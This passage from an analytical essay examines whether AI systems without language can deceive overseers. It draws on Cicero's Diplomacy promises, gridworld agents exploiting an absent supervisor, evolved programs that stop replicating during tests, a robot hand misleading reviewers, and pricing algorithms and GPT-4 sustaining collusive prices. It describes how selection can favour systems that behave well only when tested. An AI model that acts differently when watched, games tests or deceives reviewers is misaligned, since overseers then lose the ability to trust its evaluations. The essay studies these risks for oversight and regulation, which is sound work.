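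They then organised 24 games between people and copies of Cicero. Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games by chance, but it won 20. It also held more supply centres on average than people playing the same power. To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned orders before negotiating, and recorded Cicero's plans too. They counted an attempt as successful if the recipient switched to the suggested move. Cicero's attempts to persuade people succeeded 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for people's attempts to persuade each other. So Cicero's advantage seems to have come mostly from its planner.

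The same games provide some evidence on Cicero's honesty. Software that compared messages with orders found a broken commitment in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. But Cicero sent about twice as many messages per player. Including commitments to both people and programs, Cicero broke about 1.3 commitments per player in each game, and people broke about 1.4. These numbers are rough because only about half of the cases the software flagged were real, and it missed broken alliances that did not involve a specific move.

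Cicero was therefore about as reliable as the people it played against. That is a low standard for a supposedly honest program, since people lie routinely in Diplomacy, but it also doesn't fit Park and colleagues' description of Cicero as "an expert liar". The human players, who knew that a computer was playing, marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of other people's messages.

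Talking may still matter more between people. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label the tactics in messages from human games. Players who discussed specific moves tended to gain more supply centres that year (a correlation of 0.24), and eventual winners used more negotiation tactics than losers who held the same number of centres. This doesn't prove that talking helped them win, since players with good prospects may attract more conversation.

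### General-purpose language models at the board

Cicero needed specialised training, but later researchers have tried playing Diplomacy with ordinary language models. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), only three of the models tested could finish even a minimal version of the game. A few months later, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) showed in *Democratizing Diplomacy* that much smaller models could finish whole games when given a more helpful description of the board.

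Duffy and colleagues also measured how often four models, each playing France in eight games, broke their promises. One language model identified promises in the messages, and another checked them against the next set of orders. The average rate of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. Each model broke 60–78% of its promises to support a unit or join an attack, but only 10–30% of its promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models had some understanding of how much each promise would limit their strategy, and broke the most restrictive ones.

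Incompetence could produce the same pattern. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but it has to write a correct order to support an ally. The models often got support orders wrong, and the researchers counted any failure to act as a broken promise, so these rates are weak evidence of deliberate deception.

Two studies of other games partly avoid this problem. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), language models announced their next action in a game about shared resources. Their actions contradicted 44% of the announcements when the rules did not permit lying and 65% when they did. Most of the increase came from cases where a model announced one target and attacked another, which rose from 17% to 34%. Clumsiness does not easily explain why these cases doubled when lying was permitted. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) classifies broken promises by whether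 they benefit the model and harm the group, which helps to separate self-interest from error. It reports that leading models readily break public promises for their own gain.

Duffy and colleagues also had two models play with and without messages. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2 when neither could send messages. When both could, its lead was only 0.65 points, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that o3's good relationships with its allies made it reluctant to take their territory. If so, conversation can restrain a capable player as well as help it deceive. However, switching off messages did not remove what o3 had learned from text, so the experiment tested only the effect of communicating in language during the game.

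### Comparing the silent program with the talking one

Diplodocus and Cicero did about equally well against people:

| | Diplodocus (higher-ranked version) | Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | None | English |
| Human data | Moves | Moves, game messages and internet text |
| Human opponents | Knew that a program was playing | Had not been told |
| Games against people | 50 | 40 |
| Average score | 27% | 25.8% |

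Language may still have helped Cicero, despite the similar scores. Its opponents could talk too, and a silent player might have done much worse against six people who could coordinate against it. The two programs also played against different groups of people, so a small difference in their scores would mean little.

The comparison is more informative about deception. A planner alone can find when betraying an ally is advantageous and carry out the betrayal without sending messages. Language lets a program create a much wider range of false beliefs, including beliefs about long-term plans or about who is playing. In Cicero, it also seems to have added lies that the plan did not require, because the language model had learned from people who lied.

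Both programs learned from human games, so neither shows what a program could do without human data. DORA, which learned without it, is better evidence. One expert said that it picked fights it should have stayed out of and failed to cooperate with its neighbours. A player has to be trusted before it can betray anyone, and DORA had never learned how people form alliances. This supports a modified version of the argument from language, that deceiving people through their trust requires some kind of human data, though not necessarily words. However, data on human moves may not be fully separate from language. Meta's researchers did not simulate conversations when they trained Cicero's planner, because they found that records of human moves already reflected the effects of what the players had said to each other.

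Diplomacy also rewards betrayal, and every player knows promises are not binding. A program that lies to win this game may have no tendency to lie elsewhere, just as an honest person may enjoy betraying friends in the game.

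## Gridworld agents, digital organisms and ravens that act differently when watched

Cicero's lies misled other players rather than its overseers. Overseers cannot watch a system all the time, and some language models can recognise tests, partly by drawing on what they have read about tests. Systems and animals without language can also act differently when someone is watching, or give a watcher a false impression, but it is much less clear that they know anyone is there.

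### The absent supervisor

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested how reinforcement learning agents respond to a supervisor who is present only some of the time. A gridworld is a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. The short path to the goal crosses a yellow tile, and a longer path goes around it. Each round starts with a 50% chance that a supervisor is present, and the agent can observe whether one is. The agent loses another 30 points for crossing the tile only if the supervisor is present.

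The researchers wanted the agent to avoid the tile in every round. To measure this, they kept a second score, which the agent never saw, that always deducted the 30 points. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the environment, gives values that imply these totals:

| Path | Points, supervisor present | Points, supervisor absent | Hidden score, supervisor absent |
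|---|---|---|---|
| Short, across the tile | 17 | 47 | 17 |
| Long, around the tile | 41 | 41 | 41 |

An agent that always takes the long path averages 41 points. One that takes it only when the supervisor is present averages 44, but its hidden score averages 29.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. They repeated the training 20 times and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to take the short path when the supervisor was absent, which earned them many points but poor hidden scores. They differed in another environment, where A2C learned to disable its own off-switch and Rainbow ignored the switch.

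The researchers chose the word "supervisor", though. The agents received a grid of numbers, part of which showed whether the tile would reduce their score. They would have learned the same behaviour if the researchers had called that signal "ice on the tile". Leike and colleagues expected this failure, since neither algorithm could pursue any goal other than the points it observed. The 2017 agents had no exposure to language, unlike the language models that later work, such as *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), put in the same environments.

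Leike and colleagues compare the problem to the scandal over diesel cars that ran differently when they detected an emissions test. The carmakers, who knew about the regulators, designed this behavior into cars that had no such knowledge. Nobody designed the gridworld agents to take advantage of the supervisor's absence. They learned to do so because it earned more points.

One remedy that the researchers suggest is to penalise an agent for any statistical connection between its actions, A, and the presence of the supervisor, S. The usual measure of this is mutual information:

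I(A; S) = Σ p(a, s) · log₂ [ p(a, s) / ( p(a) · p(s) ) ], summed over all a and s

If A is the choice of path, this is 0 for an agent that chooses the same way whether or not the supervisor is present, and 1 bit for an agent that crosses the tile exactly when the supervisor is away. But developers can apply the penalty only if they know which signal reveals whether the supervisor is present, and they may have overlooked it.

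### Digital organisms that played dead

Charles Ofria, who studies evolution in populations of computer programs, once overlooked such a signal. He tells the story in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Lehman, Clune and colleagues. His "organisms" were short programs that copied themselves with occasional random mutations. Those that performed certain tasks ran faster and so copied themselves faster.

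Ofria wanted to study how organisms become robust to harmful mutations, so he tried to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

Copying rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs, and they had evolved to stop copying themselves in response. They appeared not to replicate at all in the test, but outside it they replicated faster than their ancestors. Changing the inputs to resemble those of the ordinary environment helped, but the rates kept rising. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each line of descent and removing, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its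 ancestors.

This is a researcher's recollection, with no data on how many populations behaved this way. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists and chose the best of 90 submissions, so the collection favours surprising events. They describe it as fact-checked, and the people involved tell the stories themselves. This is enough evidence that the behaviour can happen, but not of how often it does.

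Park and colleagues list the case under "cheating the safety test", which makes it sound more sinister than it was, because the test was a control in an experiment on evolution and had nothing to do with safety. No organism learned about the test or had any record of it. Organisms that failed were eliminated, while those that happened to stop at the right moment left descendants, so the population came to contain programs suited to the test.

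### The hand that seemed to grasp

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives the original account of the simulated robot hand that fooled its reviewers by moving between the camera and the object. The training method shows that the hand needed little information about the reviewers to do this.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the method but not the hand. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network called the reward predictor then learns to assign rewards that would explain these choices, using the formula

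P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / [ exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) ]

where R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards in the two clips. Equal totals give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The agent trains on the predicted rewards, so people need to judge less than 1% of what it does.

The hand therefore received numbers from a network that imitated people's judgements, not directly from people. The reviewers judged by what they could see on a screen, and OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped them judge depth.

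The hand misled its reviewers about what was happening in front of them, whereas the gridworld agents behaved well only when someone was watching.

### Responding to a cue or modelling an observer

Each of these behaviours has two possible explanations. The system may have learned to respond to a cue, such as a certain input or camera angle. Or it may have a model of an observer who can see some things but not others and forms beliefs from what they see. Only a system with such a model could work out how to mislead an overseer in a situation it had never encountered.

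Another story collected by Lehman and colleagues shows how easily a system that is only following a cue can seem to understand its task. Researchers evolved neural networks to learn which objects were safe to eat and which were poisonous. Food and poison always appeared in turn, so some networks did very well by alternating between eating and not eating, ignoring nearly everything about the objects. This stopped working once the researchers randomised the order.

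Animal researchers have long had the same difficulty. Early in the twentieth century, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, but he was responding to small, unintended movements by his questioners. Beran (2012) complains in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?* that some researchers still fail to guard against such cues.

Cues are especially hard to rule out in research on whether animals understand what others see. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* discusses experiments in which a low-ranking chimpanzee preferred to approach food when a dominant chimpanzee had not seen where it was hidden. The low-ranking chimpanzee may have understood what the other had seen, or it may have followed a rule that rivals go for food after facing it with their eyes open. Researchers call following such a rule behaviour reading, because it relies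 only on what the animal can observe about others and requires no notion of seeing.

Penn and Povinelli raised this objection in 2007 against claims about many species, including birds that hide food. If another bird watches a scrub jay hide food, the jay later moves the food to a new place. Some researchers concluded that the jays take the other bird's perspective. According to *After 150 years of watching*, Penn and Povinelli reply that the jays have simply learned to move their food after another bird has watched them. Removing the other bird before the jay moves its food doesn't rule out this explanation, because the jay may remember which way the other bird was facing. If an animal has ever seen its competitor, a rule about the competitor's behaviour can explain the result.

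### Ravens and the peephole

*Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner, 2016) describes an experiment designed to meet this objection. Ravens also hide food and steal it from each other. When another raven is watching, they finish hiding food sooner and return less often to improve the hiding place, since returning might reveal its location.

The experiment used two rooms with two covered windows between them, and ten ravens that people had raised by hand. It had three stages:

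1. Each raven hid food in one room while another raven was next door. In half of these trials the windows were open and the birds could see each other. In the other half the covers were closed and they could only hear each other.
2. The researchers then taught each raven to use a small peephole in one of the covers. The raven watched through it while a person hid cheese in the next room, then went in to find the cheese. One bird seemed afraid of the peepholes and dropped out.
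3. Finally, the nine remaining ravens hid food with the covers closed and one peephole open. The next room was empty, but a hidden loudspeaker played the calls and wingbeats of another raven.

In the final stage, a raven had no competitor to look at. It had never seen another raven use a peephole or lost food because of one, so it could draw only on its own experience of looking through one.

In the peephole trials, the ravens behaved much as they had when another bird could see them. They finished hiding food faster than when the covers were closed and the peepholes blocked (P = 0.012), and they went back to improve hiding places less often (P = 0.024). Each P-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the peephole had no effect. The peephole trials did not differ significantly from the open-window trials in speed (P = 0.08) or in how often the birds improved hiding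 places (P = 0.94). But with only nine birds, this is weak evidence that the behaviour was the same, especially for speed.

Sound alone cannot explain the result, because the ravens had also heard a neighbour in the trials with closed windows and had not taken these precautions. The open peephole is harder to rule out as a cause. The ravens had learned to associate it with cheese, so some of their hurry might have come from expecting more. Bugnyar and colleagues argue that the birds were not generally disturbed, since they went back to look at their hiding places about as often as before and held back only from touching them. This makes simple nervousness unlikely, but a trial with an open peephole and silence, which the design lacked, would have been more convincing.

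The ravens' understanding also had limits. If they had worked out what someone at the peephole could see, they should have hidden food out of view. On average they made 2.78 hiding places out of view and 1.78 in view, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.297).

### A test that can separate the explanations

*An avian perspective on simulating other minds* describes an idea from the psychologist Cecilia Heyes that the peephole experiment adapts. A chimpanzee would try on two pairs of goggles, one transparent and one opaque, that differ visibly only in colour, and then meet other chimpanzees wearing them. If it treated the wearers differently, it would have to be relying on what it had been able to see through each pair.

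The general method is to present the animal or program with a new sign that it is being watched. The sign should not resemble the old ones, and the subject should never have been rewarded or punished for taking precautions when it was present. The subject must still have had some other way to learn what the sign means. A subject that has only learned to respond to a cue will ignore the new sign until rewards teach it otherwise. One with a model of an observer should take its usual precautions the first time.

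To explain why, Bugnyar and colleagues use the psychologist Andrew Whiten's proposal that an animal represents a mental state if it groups many causes and effects under one internal code. Suppose there are ten signs that a rival can see the animal and ten precautions against theft. Linking each sign to each precaution separately takes 100 links, but linking them all through the single idea "it can see me" takes 20. An animal with that idea has to learn only one new link, from the peephole to "it can see me", to apply all ten precautions. The ravens changed two behaviours in a new situation, which fits this account.

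Other animals can fail such tests, as dogs did in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others' visual access*. Passing may not be conclusive. *Submentalizing or Mentalizing in a Level 1 Perspective-Taking Task* points out that someone could learn that others do not interact with objects behind opaque barriers, and act on this without thinking about what those others see. Its design for human participants uses two telescopes, one of which makes a particular object invisible. Both have transparent lenses, so participants cannot use a rule about opaque barriers to tell them apart.

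None of the studies described here tested the gridworld agents for transfer. A fair test would first let an agent use a camera to look into other rooms for an unrelated task, and later place a camera above the yellow tile. If the agent avoided the tile from the start, a learned cue would be a poor explanation. The 2017 agents would almost certainly fail, because they had learned only one signal of supervision and the points that went with it. A language model might pass without having used a camera, because its training text describes what cameras do.

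The raven results suggest that an individual's own experience can sometimes take the place of such reading. This counts against the strong version of the argument from language, that language is necessary in principle. But the ravens were guarding food from a rival, and nothing suggests that they knew they were in an experiment. Understanding what a rival can see is also simpler than understanding what it believes, and strategic deception involves false beliefs. *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks* (Bugnyar, 2017) discusses a study in which great apes passed a false-belief test developed for infants too young to speak. The test records where the subject looks while waiting for somebody to act. Researchers still disagree about how much these animals understand.

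### Why a regulator should still care about cues

A system can mislead a test if something distinguishes the test from ordinary use and training or selection favours different behaviour in the two. The system does not need to know that it is an AI model or that tests exist. Ofria's organisms show why a regulator would be mistaken to trust a model's test results on the grounds that a model without language cannot recognise a test.

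Selection can increase the share of systems that behave well only in tests, even if no system learns anything. Suppose a developer has 1,000 versions of a program. Of these, 900 break a safety rule everywhere, 90 never break it, and 10 break it only outside the test. If the developer discards every version that fails, 100 remain, and the share that behaves well only in the test has risen from 1% to 10%. All 100 passed, so the developer cannot use the test results to tell those 10 from the other 90.

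The danger depends on how developers use the test. A single inspection by outsiders puts little pressure of this kind on a system that nobody trained or selected to pass it. The pressure is much greater if developers train against the test or keep producing new versions until one passes. Christiano and colleagues saw something similar when they collected human judgements only at the beginning of training. Some of their agents for the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced extremely long rallies. Collecting judgements throughout training worked better. A regulator should therefore ask how many versions a developer tried, and whether the test or anything like it guided the training.

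Behaviour that depends on a cue is probably easier to correct than behaviour guided by a model of the overseer. White lines stopped the hand from fooling its reviewers, and Ofria succeeded once he monitored the organisms continuously. Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections, which would give an agent a constant incentive to behave as if the supervisor were there. A system's lack of language is some evidence that it has no model of its overseer, but not that it lacks a learned response to the test. As Leike and colleagues say of their own environments, tests can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there is none. Even if a pause exempted models without language, regulators would have to check how those models behaved in ordinary use.

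## Pricing algorithms that keep prices high without communicating

Pricing software may already be costing people money. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that over a third of the sellers had automated their prices by 2015.

Rival sellers earn more if they all keep prices high, but each can gain for a while by undercutting the others. Sellers who agree not to undercut each other form a cartel, which is illegal. When sellers keep prices high without any agreement, economists call it tacit collusion. People find this hard, especially when there are more than two sellers. The worry is that programs whose only output is a price may do it more easily.

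### How Q-learning sets a price

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. Each entry, Q(s, a), estimates the total profit that will follow from taking action a in state s, with later profits counting for less. In their simulated market, two sellers each chose from 15 prices, and the state was the pair of prices from the previous period. Each seller's table therefore had 225 rows and 15 columns, or 3,375 entries.

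After each period the program updates one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ π + δ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is the largest entry in that state's row. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards the new evidence, and δ sets how much the next period counts compared with this one. The main experiment used α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95.

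Suppose both sellers have been charging a high price, and the program's table gives 6.00 for undercutting and 5.97 for keeping the price. The program undercuts and earns 0.40, more than usual. But the best entry in the next state is only 5.60, because the rival tends to respond with a low price. The new evidence is 0.40 + 0.95 × 5.60 = 5.72, so the entry for undercutting becomes 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × 5.72 = 5.958. That is below 5.97, so the program has learned to keep its price high in this situation, although nothing in the table represents a rival or a threat.

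The program learns only about the prices it charges, so it also has to try ones that look bad. At first it picks prices at random, but it does so less often as training goes on.

### High prices in a simulated market

With costs and demand as Calvano and colleagues set them, two competing sellers who ignored the future would charge about 1.47, and a monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.93. The researchers measured success by the profit gain

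Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

which is 0 under full competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of experimentation, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. In the main experiment it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

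High prices alone do not prove collusion, because programs that had failed to learn might also charge too much. For economists, collusion requires a scheme that rewards sellers for keeping prices high and punishes them for undercutting. To look for such a scheme, the researchers waited until the programs had settled, then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other program responded by cutting its own price, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54, and in most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced that program's total profit.

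The programs also charged much less when they gave future profits little weight, which made retaliation a weak deterrent. With the discount factor δ at 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, and the coarse list of prices could account for most of what remained. This is good evidence that the high prices depended on the weight given to future profits.

### Whether the programs really punish

Several economists think that the high prices reflect incomplete learning instead. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reviews this work. When Asker and colleagues gave short-sighted programs information about what every possible price would have earned, prices fell to the competitive level. Abada and Lambin attributed the high prices to poor exploration. Den Boer and colleagues showed that prices can drop and recover after a forced cut even when the programs' strategies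 are neither optimal nor a system of punishment.

Calvano and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious* that Asker and colleagues had studied programs that explored mechanically, and that programs that explore at random do learn genuine collusion.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this claim on 1,024 pairs of programs. After reproducing the high prices and the response to a forced cut, they switched learning off. Even when they forced one program to raise its price, the other cut its own price in 960 pairs, as if it had been undercut. A rule meant to protect high prices would be unlikely to respond this way. In 914 pairs, the programs ended up at the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from every possible starting point, so they would have returned to them after any disturbance.

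The forced cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, much as Calvano and colleagues had found. But a seller who knew the partner's table and planned the best sequence of prices would have earned 17.5% more on average than the program did. By this measure, the programs kept prices high because they had never found the profitable ways to undercut. These pairs trained for a fixed time, but in five pairs trained until their behaviour was stable, as in the original study, the possible gain was 10.4%.

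The programs had also learned to cooperate only with the partners they had trained with. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues had earlier run a similar test but let the programs keep learning. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then rose again as the programs adapted.

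The newer tests make it hard to interpret the price drop as a threat against undercutting, but they cover only programs that store their estimates in a table, and other methods may do better. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms sometimes learned high prices much faster. It also reports that each algorithm was then playing the best response to the other, so incomplete learning cannot explain those runs.

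### Petrol stations and trading

Simulations cannot show what happens in real markets, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that sellers commonly use Q-learning. The best field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a study of German petrol stations, which have to report every price change to the authorities.

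No public record shows which stations use pricing software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in pricing behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, describe the method in an article with the same main title. The team measured how often each station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to oil prices and to local weather. They classed a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed most sharply within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly around the summer of 2017, when such software became widely available in Germany.

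Stations that buy software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, such as having better managers. The team therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign that its headquarters was encouraging adoption, which should not depend on any one station's manager. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%, and by much more where stations had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if all of them adopted, compared with markets where none did.

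This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, since better forecasts of demand should have helped stations without competitors too. According to a 2021 draft by Assad and colleagues, margins in markets with two stations began to rise only about a year after both had adopted the software, which is consistent with the programs having to learn. Stations in these markets also became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut by cutting their own price, but no more likely to respond to a price rise. This looks more like punishment than the behavior of the simulated programs, which reacted to both cuts and rises.

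But nobody outside the companies knows how the software works. A programmer could have written a rule to match price cuts, or competing stations might have bought the same product. The study is therefore fairly strong evidence of higher margins, but weaker evidence that the programs learned to collude on their own.

Financial markets may be more exposed, because trading programs can interact millions of times in a few days. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated speculators with private information about an asset's value. Heavy trading on such information reveals it to everyone else through the price, so speculators earn more as a group if they all trade cautiously. The simulated traders used Q-learning, according to Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop.

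The programs learned to restrain their trading and earned more than competing traders would, "without agreement, communication, or intent". An October 2023 version of the study attributes this to two mechanisms, the threat of punishment and biased learning. So both of the explanations that economists debate for high product prices may be right, under different conditions.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), the financial writer Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion" because colluding means having a secret agreement. His point matters for deciding who is to blame, but the other side of the market loses the same amount whatever the behavior is called.

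### What language models change

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models into almost the same simulated market. In each period, GPT-4 received up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The researchers instructed it to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation or telling it that the competitor was a program.

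Two copies of the model reached prices above the competitive level within 300 periods, while the Q-learning programs had typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. Prices were high both when the instructions repeated the emphasis on profit and when they pointed out that a lower price usually sells more, but the first wording brought profits close to the monopoly level. The results held for GPT-5.2, a much later model.

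To find out why, the researchers searched the models' plans for mentions of a price war. Nearly all the mentions were about avoiding one. They then rewound the simulation, replaced a model's notes with a sentence, such as one advising it to avoid drastic price drops, and let the simulation continue. The model then set substantially higher prices, so the written concern affected its behaviour.

A Q-learning program has to go through many low-price periods before its table reflects them, whereas a language model can predict a price war from descriptions in its training text. The language model also writes notes that an inspector can read, but these may not help much, since only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war.

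Language models can also divide up markets. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which firms run by language models each sold several products and came to specialise in different ones without communicating directly. The basic harm, customers paying too much, occurred with and without language, but it happened faster with language and required no special training.

### Why this is not loss of control

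The Q-learning programs have more agency while they are still learning. When Calvano and colleagues gave them new partners, the programs changed their strategies and recovered much of their profit, the kind of adaptation that *Discovering Agents* treats as a mark of agency. With learning switched off, they did far worse. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched them with a scripted seller that would keep its price high until another seller undercut it, then charge the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the programs had undercut it, and they never returned to high prices.

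Nothing suggests that these programs have situational awareness. Each row of the table is a pair of prices, so the table cannot represent that a company runs the program or that a competition authority might investigate. A November 2023 version of the trading study likewise describes its speculators as "unaware" of collusion.

The programs also do not deceive anyone in the sense used here. Customers may wrongly assume that a posted price is competitive, but the seller makes the same profit if they know it is not, as long as they still buy. The program therefore gains nothing by creating the false belief, whereas a bluff in poker fails if the opponent knows about it.

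A seller can stop a pricing program at any time by setting prices by hand, and the program does nothing to prevent this. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024) proposes changing what the program learns by adding a penalty to the Q-learning update. A large enough penalty can remove the extra profit, but the right size depends on the market. Replacing one program with another that has not trained with the remaining one also breaks the coordination, at least until the new pair has trained together.

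The people who could stop a pricing algorithm from keeping prices high may not want to, because it is making them money, as they asked, at customers' expense. This harm can arise without anyone planning it, unlike the misuse of a biological design model, where the harm comes from a user's intent. In *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI* (2020), Calvano, Harrington and colleagues warn that it can happen without people even knowing. Competition law offers limited help because it generally permits high prices if sellers neither agree nor communicate, as *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains.

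These are reasons to change competition law rather than to include pricing programs in a pause meant to prevent loss of control. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a seller's algorithm and test it in a simulated copy of the market. The authorities would have to look at prices as well as punishment, since *Learning to Charge More* describes programs that keep prices high without punishment. They would also need to check prices in the real market, because a program selected to pass the test might behave differently outside it, as Ofria's organisms did.

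## Whether learners without human data could find out what they are

The game and pricing programs might have lacked knowledge of their own training because they were all narrow, rather than because they lacked language. Testing the strong version of the argument from language, which holds that language is necessary in principle, requires a system that becomes general without learning from human text. Nobody has built one, but at least one well-funded company is trying.

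### The plan for a superlearner

David Silver, the lead author of the AlphaZero work, left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*. In April 2026 the London company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe according to Kahn's later article, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (2026). Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, also invested and gives the companies it supports access to the country's largest AI supercomputers.

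Ineffable Intelligence wants to build what Silver calls a superlearner. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe it as a system that "discovers all knowledge directly through its own experience", from motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, with no pretraining and no imitation of people. They add that it might rediscover language. Huang and Lin work for Sequoia, one of the firms that led the investment, so their page is good evidence of the company's plans but not of whether they will succeed.

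Silver has long thought that language could emerge this way. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reward is enough* that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence, including language. An agent among others that can help it would get more reward if it could tell them what it needed.

Rediscovering language would be very different from learning English, though. Suppose one agent can see which of two doors hides food, and another can open the doors. If both earn a reward when the right door opens, they can settle on one sound for the left door and another for the right. Agents in a richer world might develop something like grammar, but they would still be talking about things in that world, such as doors and food, and would have no word for Ineffable Intelligence. The argument from language depends on what people have written about AI, and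 agents that invented their own language would have none of that writing. They could only share what each had found out for itself.

Since April, news about the company has been about computing power and staff, not research results. In June, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that the company would use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips through Google. In September it added six senior people it calls cofounders, four of them from DeepMind. The superlearner is therefore still a plan. But the practical version of the argument is about the near future, and it is harder to defend when investors are funding general agents that learn without human data.

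### Where the "era of experience" still uses language

Silver and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, set out much of the reasoning behind this approach in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that future agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions, because AI developers are running out of high-quality human data and a system that imitates people cannot easily discover what people do not know.

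They expect future agents to differ from today's chatbots in four ways. An agent would have one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, whereas a chatbot handles short, separate conversations. It would act through sensors, motors and software as well as dialogue. Its rewards would come from measured outcomes, such as a patient's heart rate or a student's exam results, whereas chatbots are often trained on a person's opinion of an answer. It would plan by predicting how its actions will affect the world, without having to reason in human terms.

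These agents would still use plenty of language. In one of the essay's examples, a user asks an agent to improve their fitness. A neural network turns this request into a reward based on measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's feedback adjusts the reward. Another example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, which are human data even though they are not in English, and generated about 100 million more by trial and error.

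An agent that learns from experience may also have learned from language. Silver and Sutton expect experience to outweigh human data, while the superlearner is supposed to do without human data. An agent that takes requests in English falls outside the definition of a non-language model, even if English played only a small part in its training.

### General methods, narrow agents

The best learners without human data are still far from general. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) presented Dreamer, which learns a world model from its own experience and practises in situations the model predicts. It did well on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It was also the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human demonstrations, which takes a long series of steps such as cutting wood and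 making an iron pickaxe.

The experiment provides only limited evidence about generality. The researchers rewarded the agent for each of twelve milestones on the way to the diamond, so they had marked out the route. They also trained a new network for each task, so the agent that found diamonds could not do the other tasks.

At DeepMind, Junhyuk Oh, who will run reinforcement learning at Ineffable, worked with Farquhar and colleagues to have a computer search for the learning rule, which people normally write by hand. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), they trained many agents on 57 Atari games and adjusted the rule according to how well the agents learned. The resulting rule beat hand-written ones on those games and also worked well on games not used in the search, including a set that contains CoinRun. As with AlphaZero, only the learning method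 carried over to new games, so each agent had to learn each game from scratch.

One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones. A superlearner that forgot how to walk while learning chemistry would never accumulate general knowledge. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast episode about the two men's new company, Oak Lab, Sutton calls the problem "totally curable". If he is right, today's narrow agents are weak evidence of what agents will be like in a few years.

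### Robots that learn their own bodies

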